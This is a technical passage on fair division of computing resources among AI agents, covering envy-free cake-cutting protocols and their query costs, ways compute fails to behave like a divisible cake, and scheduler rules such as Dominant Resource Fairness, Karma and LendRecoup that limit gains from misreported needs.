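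The two trimmed hours are worth 10 points to A, but A values its own piece only 5 points more than B's or C's, because each of those pieces lost only one hour. If B got both hours, A would value B's share at 20 points and its own at 15. In this example, the agents could split the trimmed hours equally, because each agent values those hours evenly. In general, dividing the trimmings among four agents can produce new trimmings, and some cake may remain after any number of rounds.

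But the remainder gets smaller, while A's lead over B and C doesn't shrink as long as every later division is envy-free. Once the remainder is worth 5 points or less to A, A dominates both of them. If every agent outside some group dominates every agent inside it, the agents outside can keep their shares and leave. The group then divides the remainder, which is the same problem with fewer agents.

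### From no limit to a polynomial

In 1995, Steven Brams and Alan Taylor published the first step-by-step envy-free procedure for any number of agents. It always ends, but the number of queries has no upper limit, even for four agents. *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-Free Cake Cutting Protocol for Four Agents* (Aziz and Mackenzie, 2015) gave a procedure that needs at most 203 cuts. Their *Discrete and Bounded Envy-free Cake Cutting Protocol for Any Number of Agents* (2016) gave the first limit that depends only on the number of agents, *n*. The limit is a tower of six *n*'s, each the exponent of the one below. For four agents, the top three levels alone come to 4²⁵⁶, a number with 155 digits.

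The tower arose because the protocol saves a vast number of partial divisions so it can later exchange shares within some of them without conflicts. In September 2026, *Cutting Down the Tower* (Ye and Bai, 2026) showed that the number saved need only be polynomial in *n*. The trimming step still took exponentially many queries. *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) used randomness to avoid this, and *The Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division* (Farhadi and Hajiaghayi, 2026) lowered Mackenzie and Suzuki's bound. In November 2026, Aziz avoided the exponential number of queries without using randomness.

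| Protocol | Date | Queries for *n* agents, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Brams and Taylor | 1995 | finite, but without a limit |
| Aziz and Mackenzie | 2016 | a tower of six *n*'s |
| Ye and Bai | September 2026 | 2ⁿ times a power of *n* |
| Mackenzie and Suzuki | October 2026 | about *n*³⁰ on average |
| Farhadi and Hajiaghayi | November 2026 | *n*¹² log *n* on average |
| Aziz | November 2026 | *n*⁶ log *n* |

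A scheduler that relies on such a protocol also needs the protocol's proof to be correct. *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption* (Psomas, 2026) reports that two researchers found a five-agent counterexample to an earlier version of the 2016 protocol. Psomas knows of no error in the revised version but admits not understanding it. Psomas's own protocol needs more queries than Ye and Bai's, but its description and proof fit in a few pages. Language models generated the proofs, and Psomas checked them line by line. Aziz also worked with language models and had the main theorem checked in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof.

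### One round of Aziz's protocol

Aziz's main protocol repeats four steps:

1. **Cut.** One agent divides the remaining cake into *n* pieces that it values equally.
2. **Trim.** The scheduler shortens some of the pieces so that each agent can take a different one without envy. At least one piece stays whole, so the cutter's share is worth exactly 1/*n* of the remaining cake to it. Unless the new trimmings are worthless to the cutter, it now has a lead over some agent with a trimmed piece. If everyone outside some group now dominates everyone inside it, the outsiders leave.
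3. **Reassign.** Otherwise, the scheduler looks for a lead that it can turn into a new domination. If necessary, it passes the new shares around a circle of agents, giving each one a share that it values almost as much as its own.
4. **Repair.** Passing shares around can cause slight envy. The scheduler places *n* − 1 tiny slices, called buffers, in front of each agent's accumulated share and a large, nearly equal part of the trimmings behind it. It then trims again. The cuts reach only the buffers, and so little cake remains that the chosen lead becomes a domination.

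The third step is needed because the cutter's lead may be over an agent it already dominates. Aziz and Mackenzie's four-agent paper gives a three-agent example. If B gets the trimmed piece in two successive rounds, the cutter, A, gains two leads over B and may have none over C. B and C then swap their shares from the round in which B would lose less by swapping, which gives A a lead over each of them.

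The trimming step takes the most queries, because the right cuts depend on which agent gets which piece. Ten agents can take ten pieces in about 3.6 million ways. Earlier protocols searched through the possible orders of agents and pieces, which could take exponentially many queries. Aziz rounds the questions for all possible assignments to a common grid, so one table of answers covers every assignment. The protocol then tests the median of the resulting estimates. Each failed test rules out at least half of the remaining assignments, so ten agents need at most 22 tests.

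One trimming takes on the order of *n*⁵ log *n* queries. Each repaired round adds at least one pair in which one agent dominates another, and there are at most *n*² such pairs. The total is therefore on the order of *n*⁷ log *n* queries, the bound in the theorem that Lean checked. An appendix, based on a note by Ariel Procaccia, uses several cuts by the same agent at once, so the number of trimmings grows only in proportion to *n* and the bound falls to *n*⁶ log *n*.

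### What the queries would cost

The size of the group makes an enormous difference. In October 2026, CNN reported on a team of about 950 Claude agents that had searched DNA databases for Anthropic. The table compares a group of that size with a group of ten, ignoring constants and using logarithms to base 2:

| Agents | Even–Paz, *n* log *n* | Least possible for envy-freeness, *n*² | Aziz, *n*⁶ log *n* |
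|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 | 100 | about 3 million |
| 950 | about 9,400 | about 900,000 | about 7 × 10¹⁸ |

Even–Paz guarantees only proportional shares. The middle column gives the lower bound that Procaccia proved in 2009 for all envy-free protocols without randomness. Farhadi and Hajiaghayi show that randomness can't improve on its order of growth. A protocol much faster than Aziz's may therefore be possible.

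Software could answer three million questions about a single night, which people could never do. At a million answers a second, ten agents would need about three seconds and 950 agents about 230,000 years. These estimates leave out constant factors, which also matter. With the settings in Aziz's paper, a single trimming for ten agents can take up to about 30 million queries, and the *n*⁶ log *n* version may need eleven trimmings before it can continue with a smaller group. The worst case for ten agents is therefore a few hundred million queries, which would take several minutes to answer at the same rate.

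These times assume that an ordinary program answers from a stored valuation. A language model that took a second per answer would need about 35 days for three million queries. It would also make mistakes. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 8 percent of simple ranking questions falsely in the matching experiment described earlier. Even one error in a thousand would mean about 3,000 false answers, any of which could leave the agent without its guarantee.

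But an agent that can store its valuation in a program could often give the whole valuation to the scheduler instead. If every agent's value per minute is constant within blocks of time, the scheduler can then split each block equally, as described earlier, without more queries. Each agent gets exactly 1/*n* of the value, and an envy-free protocol guarantees no more than that. The long protocols are useful mainly when valuations are too complicated to write down.

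Query counts also leave out the scheduler's calculations. Aziz's trimming routine tracks every possible assignment of pieces to agents, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them for 20 agents. Mackenzie and Suzuki's randomised protocol keeps both queries and calculations polynomial, but its bound of *n*³⁰ queries is 10³⁰ for ten agents.

Exact envy-freeness can also require very thin slices. With ten agents, each buffer in Aziz's main protocol is worth at most 1/80,000 of the trimmings. If the trimmings were a twelve-hour night, with every hour valued equally, each buffer would last at most about half a second, and in the worst case about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. A real scheduler would have to round such slices and accept a little envy.

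The guarantee only needs to cover parties with separate claims, and there may be far fewer of these than there are agents. The 950 Claude agents all worked for one company, so they did not need protection from one another. If ten owners each ran 95 agents, the scheduler could divide the machine among the owners and let each owner organise its own agents.

None of these bounds removes the incentive to lie. An honest agent remains free of envy however many others misreport, but a cutter that knows what the others want can still gain by cutting unequal pieces. Kurokawa and colleagues' result, described earlier, rules out a strategy-proof version of Aziz's protocol, because it applies to any envy-free procedure with such a bound on its number of queries.

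### One unbroken share each

All the general protocols above may give an agent many separate slots. An envy-free division that gives each agent one unbroken share always exists, but no finite protocol can always find one. Stromquist's proof of this, mentioned earlier for three agents, also covers larger groups, and it holds even if the number of queries may depend on the valuations. For some valuations, the cuts must fall at exact points that no finite set of answers can determine.

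A scheduler can still get as close to envy-free as it likes. If the whole cake is worth 1 to each agent, a division is ε-envy-free when no agent values another's share more than ε above its own. *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Five Agents* (Filos-Ratsikas, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that is easiest to follow with three agents. The scheduler picks a trial time for the second cut. Each agent marks the point that splits the stretch before that time into two parts it values equally, and the scheduler makes the first cut at the middle mark. Whichever agent then takes the last piece, the other two can share the first two pieces without envying each other. The scheduler moves the trial time later until no agent prefers the last piece to both of the first two, and one agent is indifferent between the last piece and its favourite of the first two. That agent takes the last piece.

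For the three agents in the Selfridge–Conway example, this happens at 8 hours 40 minutes. A's mark is then at 4:20, B's at 3:10 and C's at 3:20, so the first cut goes at 3:20. C values all three pieces at 20 points and takes the last. B takes the first and A takes the second, and each values its own piece at 26.67 points. The scheduler can find the second cut by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Twenty halvings narrow a twelve-hour range to about 0.04 seconds.

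For five agents, the method prepares four pieces that any four of the agents can share without envying one another, and the number of queries grows with the cube of log(1/ε). Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, independently found a method for five agents whose number of queries grows only with the square of that logarithm. They also prove that for seven or more agents the number of queries must grow at least as fast as the cube root of 1/ε, which rules out a similarly efficient method, but the case of six is open.

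That limit matters little at the precision a scheduler needs. If ε is one minute of an evenly valued twelve-hour night, 1/ε is 720, and its cube root is about 9. According to Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, a method by Simina Brânzei and Noam Nisan needs on the order of *n*/ε queries for any number of agents. For ten agents that is about 7,200 queries, compared with three million for an exact division into broken shares.

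The harder part is finding the cuts once the agents have answered. A scheduler can do this quickly for up to five agents. For seven or more, Mackenzie and Suzuki show that a method that was fast for every set of valuations and every ε would also yield fast algorithms that researchers have long sought for several other problems. Trying every way to place nine cuts on whole minutes of the night would mean checking more than 10²⁰ divisions.

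## Does compute behave like a cake?

The procedures described so far assume that an agent values a share at the sum of its values for the parts, that the scheduler can cut anywhere without overhead, and that every agent is present before the first cut. Many computing jobs don't meet these conditions, so a division can be envy-free according to every agent's report and still leave an agent with nothing it can use.

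### Half the GPUs, none of the value

Suppose P and Q share a machine with eight GPUs for a night. P's job needs all eight at once and can't run on fewer, while Q can use any number. P can't express its need in an additive report, so it reports that each GPU is worth 12.5 of its 100 points. If the scheduler gives each agent four GPUs for the whole night, both agents' reports value the two shares at 50 points each. The division is envy-free, but P can't run its job.

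P doesn't envy Q by its true valuation either, because Q's four GPUs would be just as useless to P. With additive values, an envy-free division of the whole cake is always proportional, but here P values both shares at 0 and the whole machine at 100. *Towards More Expressive Cake Cutting*, by Caragiannis, Lai and Procaccia, gives a more extreme case. If two agents each need the entire cake, any division that gives both something is envy-free but worthless to both.

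Large training jobs often have such needs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 63 machines on which one job needed 60 at once. The scheduler either allocated all 60 or kept the job waiting, since a job with only some of its machines would have held them idle. A large job may also be unable to start because the free GPUs are scattered over several machines, as *Reducing Fragmentation and Starvation in GPU Clusters through Dynamic Multi-Objective Scheduling* (2025) explains.

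P's problem disappears if the scheduler divides the hours instead of the GPUs and gives each agent all eight GPUs for six hours. But the value of hours may not be additive either. Suppose P and Q each need the machine for three hours between 8 p.m. and midnight. For each agent, the first two hours are worth nothing without a third, and a fourth adds nothing. An additive report would put 25 points on each of the four hours, so an equal split would appear to give each agent 50 points, even though both would miss their deadline. At most one job can finish, and only if one agent gets at least three of the four hours.

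Processor time and memory are also worth little without each other. Suppose both agents put 50 points on a machine's processor cores and 50 on its memory. Giving P all the cores and Q all the memory is envy-free according to their reports, but neither can run a program. Dividing resources that agents need together requires different rules, which some compute schedulers already use.

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured coding agents on a machine of this size. At their peaks, 32 to 64 agents would fill its memory while using less than 36 percent of its processor capacity, so an extra core would help little without more memory. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that other resources can be the limit, with the processor limiting one set of coding tasks and the disk limiting another.

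Even an honest agent may not know what a given amount of memory is worth to it. Zheng and colleagues found that peak memory ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB across tasks, and that the number of steps an agent took barely predicted its peak. In the most extreme case, the peak was 15.4 times the average. An agent given only its average requirement would have run out of memory, and it would have lost its work if the operating system had killed it.

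### Four hours in two pieces

The model also ignores the value an agent loses when its time is interrupted. Suppose A, B and C use Selfridge–Conway to divide the night, from hour 0 to hour 12. C needs any four consecutive hours, so its additive report values all hours equally. B actually does value all hours equally. A values each of the last six hours twice as much as each of the first six.

A cuts at hours 6 and 9. B trims the six-hour piece to hours 3–6, so that all three main pieces last three hours. C takes hours 9–12. B has to take the trimmed piece, and A gets hours 6–9. C then divides the trimmings into three one-hour parts. B picks hour 2–3, which is next to its main piece, A picks hour 0–1, and C gets hour 1–2.

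The procedure has used all five cuts. C has four hours, a third of the night, and by its report it envies nobody. But its job needs four hours in a row, and it has one hour early in the night and three at the end, so it can't run the job. B does have four hours in a row, so by C's true valuation, C envies B. C could have avoided this by taking hours 3–6 and then picking the hour before them, but by its report that piece was no better. Switching to another procedure wouldn't fully solve the problem, because no finite procedure can guarantee three agents unbroken shares without envy.

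If C can save its work and resume later, the time it loses to an interruption depends on the job. In *CRIUgpu* (2025), saving a training job on one H100 GPU took 77 seconds and restoring it took 39, so C would lose about two of its 240 minutes. Large jobs can lose much more. On Lablup's cluster, saving took 18 to 32 seconds, but reloading after a restart took a median of 31 minutes, which would be 13 percent of C's time. Such a job couldn't finish loading within one of the twenty-minute parts from the earlier Selfridge–Conway example.

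The machine may also need a break between agents, for instance to erase the previous job's data. *Mind the Gap* (Elkind, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong, 2020) shows that proportional shares may then be impossible. If each break lasts half an hour and three agents get one stint each, the breaks take up an hour. Agents that value all hours equally can then get 3 hours 40 minutes each, less than a third of the night. The Selfridge–Conway division above has four handovers, so it would lose two hours.

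Elkind and colleagues instead guarantee each agent its maximin share, the most it could guarantee itself if it divided the night into stints, with breaks between them, and received the worst one. Here that is 3 hours 40 minutes. Their procedure works like Dubins–Spanier, except that each agent marks off a piece worth its maximin share and the scheduler adds a break after each piece. No finite number of queries can always determine an agent's exact maximin share, but the scheduler can approximate it to any desired precision.

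Caragiannis and colleagues let agents report the shortest stretch they can use. They consider agents that value all their usable time equally, apart from stretches that are too short. If an agent can use *d* hours in total and needs at least λ hours at a time, a modified Dubins–Spanier procedure for *n* agents guarantees it at least this fraction of its total value:

$$\frac{1}{n} - \frac{2(n-1)}{n}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{d}.$$

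When three agents share the night, an agent that can use all of it but needs at least an hour at a time is guaranteed 2 hours 40 minutes instead of four hours. If it needs three hours or more at a time, it is guaranteed nothing. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that no procedure can offer a better general guarantee of this form.

### Agents that arrive late

Agents may submit jobs throughout the day, so the scheduler may have to promise time to some before others arrive. Walsh (2010) proves in *Online Cake Cutting* that no procedure can then be proportional or envy-free. The scheduler must assign the first share without the valuations of agents that haven't arrived, and one of those agents may want exactly that share.

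Walsh adapts cut-and-choose to this situation. The first agent cuts off a fair share and waits. The next agent to arrive either takes that share and leaves, or lets the waiting agent have it. Whichever agent remains cuts off the next share.

In one of Walsh's examples, applied to a twelve-hour night, three agents book their time during the afternoon. P wants only hours 6–12, Q only 4–12, and R only 0–9. P arrives first and cuts off hours 0–8, which contain a third of what it wants. Q takes them because they contain half of what it wants. P then cuts off hours 8–10. R takes these because they contain the only hour it can still use, and P gets hours 10–12.

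R ends up with one of the nine hours it wanted and values Q's share eight times as much as its own. Q can't use the first four hours of its share, which R could have used. But the procedure does guarantee a weaker property that Walsh calls forward proportionality, which means that an honest agent gets a fair share of the value that was left when it arrived. An honest agent also never envies a share that another agent receives while it is waiting.

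Agents can also manipulate the result by changing when they arrive. In another of Walsh's examples, the last agent to arrive would have received less if it had arrived one place earlier, so an agent can sometimes gain by delaying its request.

The procedure can also work when the agents know only the maximum number that might come, but it can divide the hours very unevenly. Suppose up to ten agents might come, only three do, and all three value every hour equally. The first two get little more than an hour each. If the third knows that nobody else is coming, it takes the rest, which is at least nine hours.

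### Rate limits, locks and licences

Some kinds of tool access are easy to divide. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a request allowance that refills continuously. In an example from Anthropic's *Rate Limits API*, one workspace gets 1,000 of its organisation's 4,000 requests per minute. Four agents could each get 1,000 and work at the same time.

Quotas of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, are just as easy to divide, but their value may not be additive. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one session of a coding agent can use 50,000 to 500,000 tokens, and that an agent that fails partway typically loses its work. Suppose four agents need 100,000 tokens each and share a quota of 300,000. If each gets 75,000, none finishes, although the quota was enough for three.

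An exclusive lock, which lets only one agent at a time change a file or database, can't be divided while an agent holds it. *CoAgent* (2026) explains that an AI agent can take minutes to make one set of changes, and that conventional locking loses nearly all the benefit of running agents in parallel. If six agents each need the same lock for ten minutes, the last waits fifty. *CoAgent* instead tells agents about conflicting changes and lets them repair their own work. Agents using it were 1.4 times as fast as agents working one after another.

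A licence can be equally indivisible. On Lablup's cluster, some machines lacked valid GPU licences after a hardware replacement, and the 60-machine job couldn't start for hours. The operators solved this with floating licences, which aren't tied to one machine.

*Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees with Fairer Endings* (2025) points out that envy-freeness can be impossible even with two agents and one item. If both agents want the only licence, whoever doesn't get it envies the other. If the licence can change hands easily, the agents can take turns, and the scheduler is back to dividing time. Otherwise, the scheduler can hold a lottery, which is fair before the draw but not afterwards.

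With several licences, the scheduler can aim for envy-freeness up to one item. Suppose P and Q both value three licences at 60, 30 and 10 points. If they take turns choosing and P goes first, P gets 70 points and Q gets 30. Q envies P, but the division meets the standard because Q would not envy P if P's best licence were removed, leaving P with 10 points. If a coin toss decides who chooses first, each agent also gets 50 points on average. With a single licence, any allocation meets the standard.

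Taking turns is guaranteed to meet this standard only if values are additive. *FAIRFORMER* (2026) describes a method that assumes only that an extra item never makes a bundle worse. The scheduler gives each item to an agent that nobody envies. If every agent is envied, some agents must envy one another in a circle, and they exchange bundles until there is an agent nobody envies. But two agents that each need the same pair of licences may end up with one each, which causes no envy and is useless to both.

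### Jobs that do fit

The cake model fits best when a job consists of many small, independent tasks. Caragiannis and colleagues mention a shared backup server, where each agent can use any time its own computer is idle and can resume its backup even in a very short slot.

A batch of short agent tasks behaves almost like a cake. The coding tasks that Zheng and colleagues measured took a median of about eight minutes. An agent that runs such tasks one after another for four hours typically loses no more than one unfinished task at the end, or about 3 percent of its time. Splitting the four hours into two stints would raise the loss to at most about 7 percent.

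The cake model can also fit different types of machine, if each job runs on a single machine and all hours on the same type are interchangeable. A GPU can itself be divided quite finely. *SCEPSY* (White, Wagenländer and colleagues, 2026) treats GPU capacity as almost continuous when allocating it to language models, although a language model that spans several GPUs needs fast connections between them.

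A scheduler can make the cake-cutting model fit more jobs by choosing what to divide and when. If it divides the hours of a whole machine, each agent gets GPUs, processor cores and memory together. If it closes the list of requests at 8 p.m., the group of agents is fixed for the night.

Cake-cutting is most useful when agents can move their work to different hours. *ToolSched* (2026) notes that the timing of a tool call barely affects a language model, because the result becomes part of its next input whenever it arrives. A scheduler can therefore postpone a call without disturbing the agent's reasoning, but the agent's owner may still need the answer by a certain time.

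## How do compute schedulers handle agents that overstate their needs?

With most compute schedulers, users report what a job needs, not what each hour is worth to them. Users can exaggerate their needs too. In the slides *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues describe a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy for a set share of the time, such as 80 percent. Some users ran pointless loops to reach the threshold.

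Some rules directly reward exaggeration. Suppose a scheduler is designed to keep as much as possible of a cluster with 100 processors and 100 GB of memory busy. Two agents have tasks that each need one processor and 2 GB. If one agent claims two processors per task, its tasks seem to use the cluster more fully, so the scheduler favours it. The standard fair rules remove this reward, at least while agents' needs stay the same.

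### Sharing one resource

Max–min fairness makes the smallest allocation as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on, without giving any agent more than it asked for. Suppose three agents ask for 2, 5 and 9 of a cluster's 12 GPUs. An equal share would be 4, but the first agent asked for only 2, so the other two split the remaining 10 and get 5 each.

The third agent gains nothing by asking for 12, because it still gets 5. If the first agent asks for 4, it gets two GPUs that it can't use. An agent that asks for less than it needs gains nothing and may lose GPUs it could use. No agent envies another, since an agent that gets less than it asked for holds at least as much as anyone else. According to Ghodsi and colleagues, many schedulers for data centres, operating systems and networks use max–min fairness.

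### Sharing several resources

Jobs usually need both processors and memory, so it isn't obvious what an equal share means. One option is to add each agent's percentage of the processors to its percentage of the memory and make the sums equal. In an example from the slides, a cluster has 70 processors and 70 GB of memory. One agent needs two processors and 2 GB per task, and the other needs one processor and 2 GB. With equal sums, the first agent runs 15 tasks, using 43 percent of each resource. It would be better off with half the cluster to itself, because it could then run 17.5 tasks.

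*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi et al., 2011) proposes another rule. An agent's dominant share is the largest fraction it uses of any resource's total supply, and that resource is its dominant resource. The rule applies max–min fairness to the dominant shares.

In the original example, two agents share nine processors and 18 GB. Each of P's tasks needs one processor and 4 GB, and each of Q's needs three processors and 1 GB. One task takes 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory for P, so P's dominant resource is memory. Q's is processors, because one task takes 1/3 of them and only 1/18 of the memory. The scheduler always gives the next task to the agent with the smaller dominant share:

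| Next task | P's dominant share | Q's dominant share | Processors left | Memory left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 22% | 0% | 8 | 14 GB |
| Q | 22% | 33% | 5 | 13 GB |
| P | 44% | 33% | 4 | 9 GB |
| Q | 44% | 67% | 1 | 8 GB |
| P | 67% | 67% | 0 | 4 GB |

P runs three tasks and Q runs two, so each holds two thirds of its dominant resource. If each had received half of every resource, P could have run only 2.25 tasks and Q only 1.5.

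Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, give a formula for the common dominant share when agents can use any number of tasks, including fractions of one. Let $d_{ir}$ be agent *i*'s need for resource *r* as a fraction of the supply, divided by its need for its dominant resource, measured in the same way. For P, the values are 1/2 for processors and 1 for memory. For Q, they are 1 and 1/6. The common share is

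$$x = \frac{1}{\max_r \sum_i d_{ir}}.$$

The values add up to 3/2 for processors and 7/6 for memory, so processors run out first and *x* is 2/3. The same formula gives the result of a lie:

| Reports | Tasks P can run | Tasks Q can run |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 3 | 2 |
| P claims two processors per task | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| P claims 6 GB per task | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Q claims four processors per task | 3 | 1.5 |
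| Q claims 2 GB per task | 3 | 2 |

When P exaggerates its need for memory, it gets 13.5 GB but only 2.25 processors, so it can't use all of the memory. When Q does the same, it gets 2 GB that nobody else could have used.

No other lie would help either. If a lie lowers the common share or leaves it unchanged, the liar gets no more of its dominant resource than before. If the lie raises the common share, the other agents get more of everything they need. They take at least as much of the resource that ran out under honest reports, so the liar, which also needs that resource, can't get more of it. Parkes and colleagues prove the stronger result that no group of agents can gain by lying together, which matters if several agents have the same owner or run on the same model.

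The division is also envy-free. P could run more tasks with Q's share only if Q held more than two thirds of the memory, and no agent holds more than two thirds of any resource. Q's six processors and 2 GB would support only half of one of P's tasks.

### What these guarantees assume

Dominant Resource Fairness assumes that each agent needs resources in fixed proportions and wants to run as many tasks as possible. The argument above also assumes that every agent needs some of every resource, although Parkes and colleagues extend the rule to agents that don't.

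A theorem shows that no deterministic cake-cutting procedure is both strategy-proof and proportional. It doesn't apply here because its proof uses agents that would trade one hour for another at rates only they know. The agents here don't make such trades, and all processors are interchangeable. But if agent P prefers the evening and agent Q the morning, the rule can't use that difference when it allocates compute.

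Fair division is harder when agents can't use part of a task, because an efficient division may have to leave someone envious. Parkes and colleagues therefore use a version of a weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one item, in which the "item" is the resources for one of the envious agent's own tasks. They prove that no strategy-proof rule can be efficient and always meet even this standard. They also prove that no strategy-proof, efficient rule can guarantee every agent at least what it would get from an equal split. They offer an efficient rule that keeps both fairness guarantees, but agents can sometimes gain by lying.

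Fairness can also reduce the total that agents can use. With *m* resources, the dominant shares that agents can use under Dominant Resource Fairness may add up to only about 1/*m* of the highest possible total. Parkes and colleagues show that any rule that is envy-free, is strategy-proof, or guarantees each agent at least the value of an equal split can do this badly.

Stoica and Ghodsi's 2018 lecture *Multi-tenancy in Datacenters* called the rule the de facto scheduler in Hadoop and Mesos, two widely used cluster systems. It also warned that Hadoop's versions of the rule could leave resources idle or starve users when an organisation divided its share among departments and their teams. An owner that divides its share among several agents creates the same kind of hierarchy.

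### When needs change

*Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) examined usage records from Google and the database company Snowflake. For 40 to 70 percent of users, the standard deviation of demand was at least half the average. If the scheduler divides resources only once, at the start, an agent can gain by exaggerating its needs. In one of the paper's examples, three agents share six units over five periods, and agent C needs only one unit at first. If it reports one, it gets three useful units in total, but if it claims two, it gets five.

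Applying max–min fairness separately in each period removes this incentive, but it does not account for what agents received in earlier periods. In the same example, agent A receives ten units in total and C only five, although their average demand is the same.

A scheduler can correct this by equalising the totals that agents have received so far, but then an agent can gain by understating its needs. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos, 2021) gives an example with eight units per round. Agent 1 can use all eight in every round, agent 2 only in the first and third, and agent 3 only in the second.

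| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, honest | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Agent 2 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Agent 1, claiming to need nothing in round 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Agent 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Agent 1 gives up four units in the first round, so it enters the second with a lower total and takes two units that would have gone to agent 3. In the third round, it recovers three more from agent 2. Agents 1 and 2 both gain overall, and their gains come from agent 3's share. Agent 3 still envies nobody, because agent 1 also received four units in the only round that mattered to agent 3.

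Fikioris and colleagues prove that with one resource, an agent can't gain by overstating its needs and can't raise its total by more than 50 percent by understating them. They also construct cases where the gain approaches 41 percent. When there are several resources and every agent needs all of them, misreporting can't multiply an agent's total by more than 1 + ρ. If all agents have equal priority, ρ is the largest ratio of the agent's need for a resource to another agent's need for it, using the same $d_{ir}$ as before. In the original example, ρ is 6 for P and 2 for Q, so the theorem rules out only misreports that would multiply P's total by more than 7 or Q's by more than 3.

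If some agents don't need every resource, agents can again gain by overstating their needs, and the possible gain grows with the number of resources. The rule remains envy-free in all these cases. To find a lie that helps, an agent must know the other agents' future needs. Fikioris and colleagues see this as a reason to expect few such lies, but it is a weaker reason when the same agents run similar jobs every night.

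### Lending and recouping

The Karma scheduler uses credits to decide which agents can borrow units when they are scarce. It guarantees each agent a fixed fraction of an equal share, puts the rest into a common pool, and gives every agent free credits in return. An agent earns a credit for each unneeded unit of its guaranteed part that another agent borrows, and spends a credit for each unit it borrows itself.

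Vuppalapati and colleagues prove that under their scheduler, Karma, an agent never increases its total allocation by overstating its needs. An agent that perfectly foresees the others' needs can gain slightly by understating its own, but if its forecast is wrong, it can lose most of its allocation. In tests on real workloads, Karma matched the average performance of max–min fairness and reduced the disparity between users by a factor of up to 2.4.

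*Credit Fairness* presents a rule called LendRecoup, which gives lenders a firmer claim on resources. Each agent owns a fixed number of units per round. It earns one credit for every unit it lends and loses one for every unit it borrows. In a shortage, the scheduler first meets each agent's demand up to the number of units it owns, plus its credits or minus its debts. It then gives any remaining units to agents that have received little so far relative to what they own.

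Suppose three agents own one unit each. Agents 1 and 2 need two units in each of three rounds, while agent 3 needs six in the last round and none before. Under max–min fairness in each round, agents 1 and 2 get 4 units each in total and agent 3 gets 1. Under LendRecoup, agent 3 has two credits by the last round and can claim all three units, so each agent gets 3 in total.

This rule gives up full strategy-proofness. *Credit Fairness* proves that no rule can be strategy-proof, efficient and fair to lenders in its sense if it treats agents the same regardless of identity. The proof uses three agents over five rounds, again with one unit each. For agent 1, the results are:

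| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Gets if honest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Gets if it reports no need in round 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |

Agent 1 lends a unit that it could have used and gets back 1.5 units later. Agent 2's total stays at 5, and agent 3's falls from 6 to 5.5. Under LendRecoup, no agent can gain *in the current round* by misreporting in that round, but an agent that plans ahead may still have a reason to misreport.

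*Credit Fairness* also compares the rules in simulations with 50 agents and 500 rounds, based on Google's records. Under Karma, with half of each agent's share guaranteed, about 36 percent of agents did worse than if they had kept their own units and shared nothing. No agents did worse under LendRecoup or ordinary max–min fairness. The simulations took agents' demands directly from the records, so the results don't show how the rules perform when agents lie.

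### Markets and budgets

A scheduler can use a market instead of asking agents what they need. One version gives every agent an equal part of each resource and lets them trade at market prices. Stoica and Ghodsi note that the outcome maximises the product of the agents' dominant shares, which makes it a form of the Nash rule. With nine processors and 18 GB of memory, P runs 4.09 tasks and Q runs 1.64. Together they run more tasks than under Dominant Resource Fairness, and no processor or memory is left idle.

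But Q can now gain by overstating its needs. If it claims 2 GB per task instead of 1 GB, it can run 1.8 tasks, 10 percent more, while P can run only 3.6, 12 percent fewer. Q gained nothing from the same lie under Dominant Resource Fairness.

Under the Kelly rule, which Frank Kelly proposed for communication networks, each agent bids a payment and receives a share of the resource in proportion to its bid. Agent *i* pays its bid $x_i$ and gets $x_i / \sum_j x_j$ of the resource. An agent chooses its bid by weighing a larger share against a larger payment. The bid isn't a report of how much the agent values the resource, so no single bid is the honest one.

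Suppose the whole machine is worth 3 to one agent and 1 to another, and each agent's value rises in proportion to its share. In equilibrium, the first agent gets three quarters of the machine and the second gets one quarter. Their total value is 2.5, compared with 3 if the first agent had the whole machine. In general, strategic bidding never reduces the total below three quarters of the maximum, an earlier result cited in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026).

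Payment makes exaggeration expensive, but it favours richer owners. The first agent may value the machine at 3 because its job is urgent or because its owner is rich. A scheduler can avoid this by giving every owner an equal number of tokens that are worthless elsewhere. In the earlier example with two machine types, P values the first at 9 points and the second at 1, while Q values them at 1 and 9. If each has 100 tokens and bids in proportion to its values, each gets 90 percent of its preferred type and 10 percent of the other. That share is worth 8.2 points to each agent, compared with 5 from equal shares. Neither agent can do better by changing only its own bids.

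Proportional bidding also protects an agent against any bids by the others. Let $v_j$ be the fraction of its total value that the agent places on type *j*, and let it bid the same fraction of its budget. If the other *n* − 1 agents together bid $q_j$ budgets on that type, the agent's share of its total value is

$$\sum_j v_j \cdot \frac{v_j}{v_j+q_j} \;\ge\; \frac{\left(\sum_j v_j\right)^2}{\sum_j (v_j+q_j)} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}.$$

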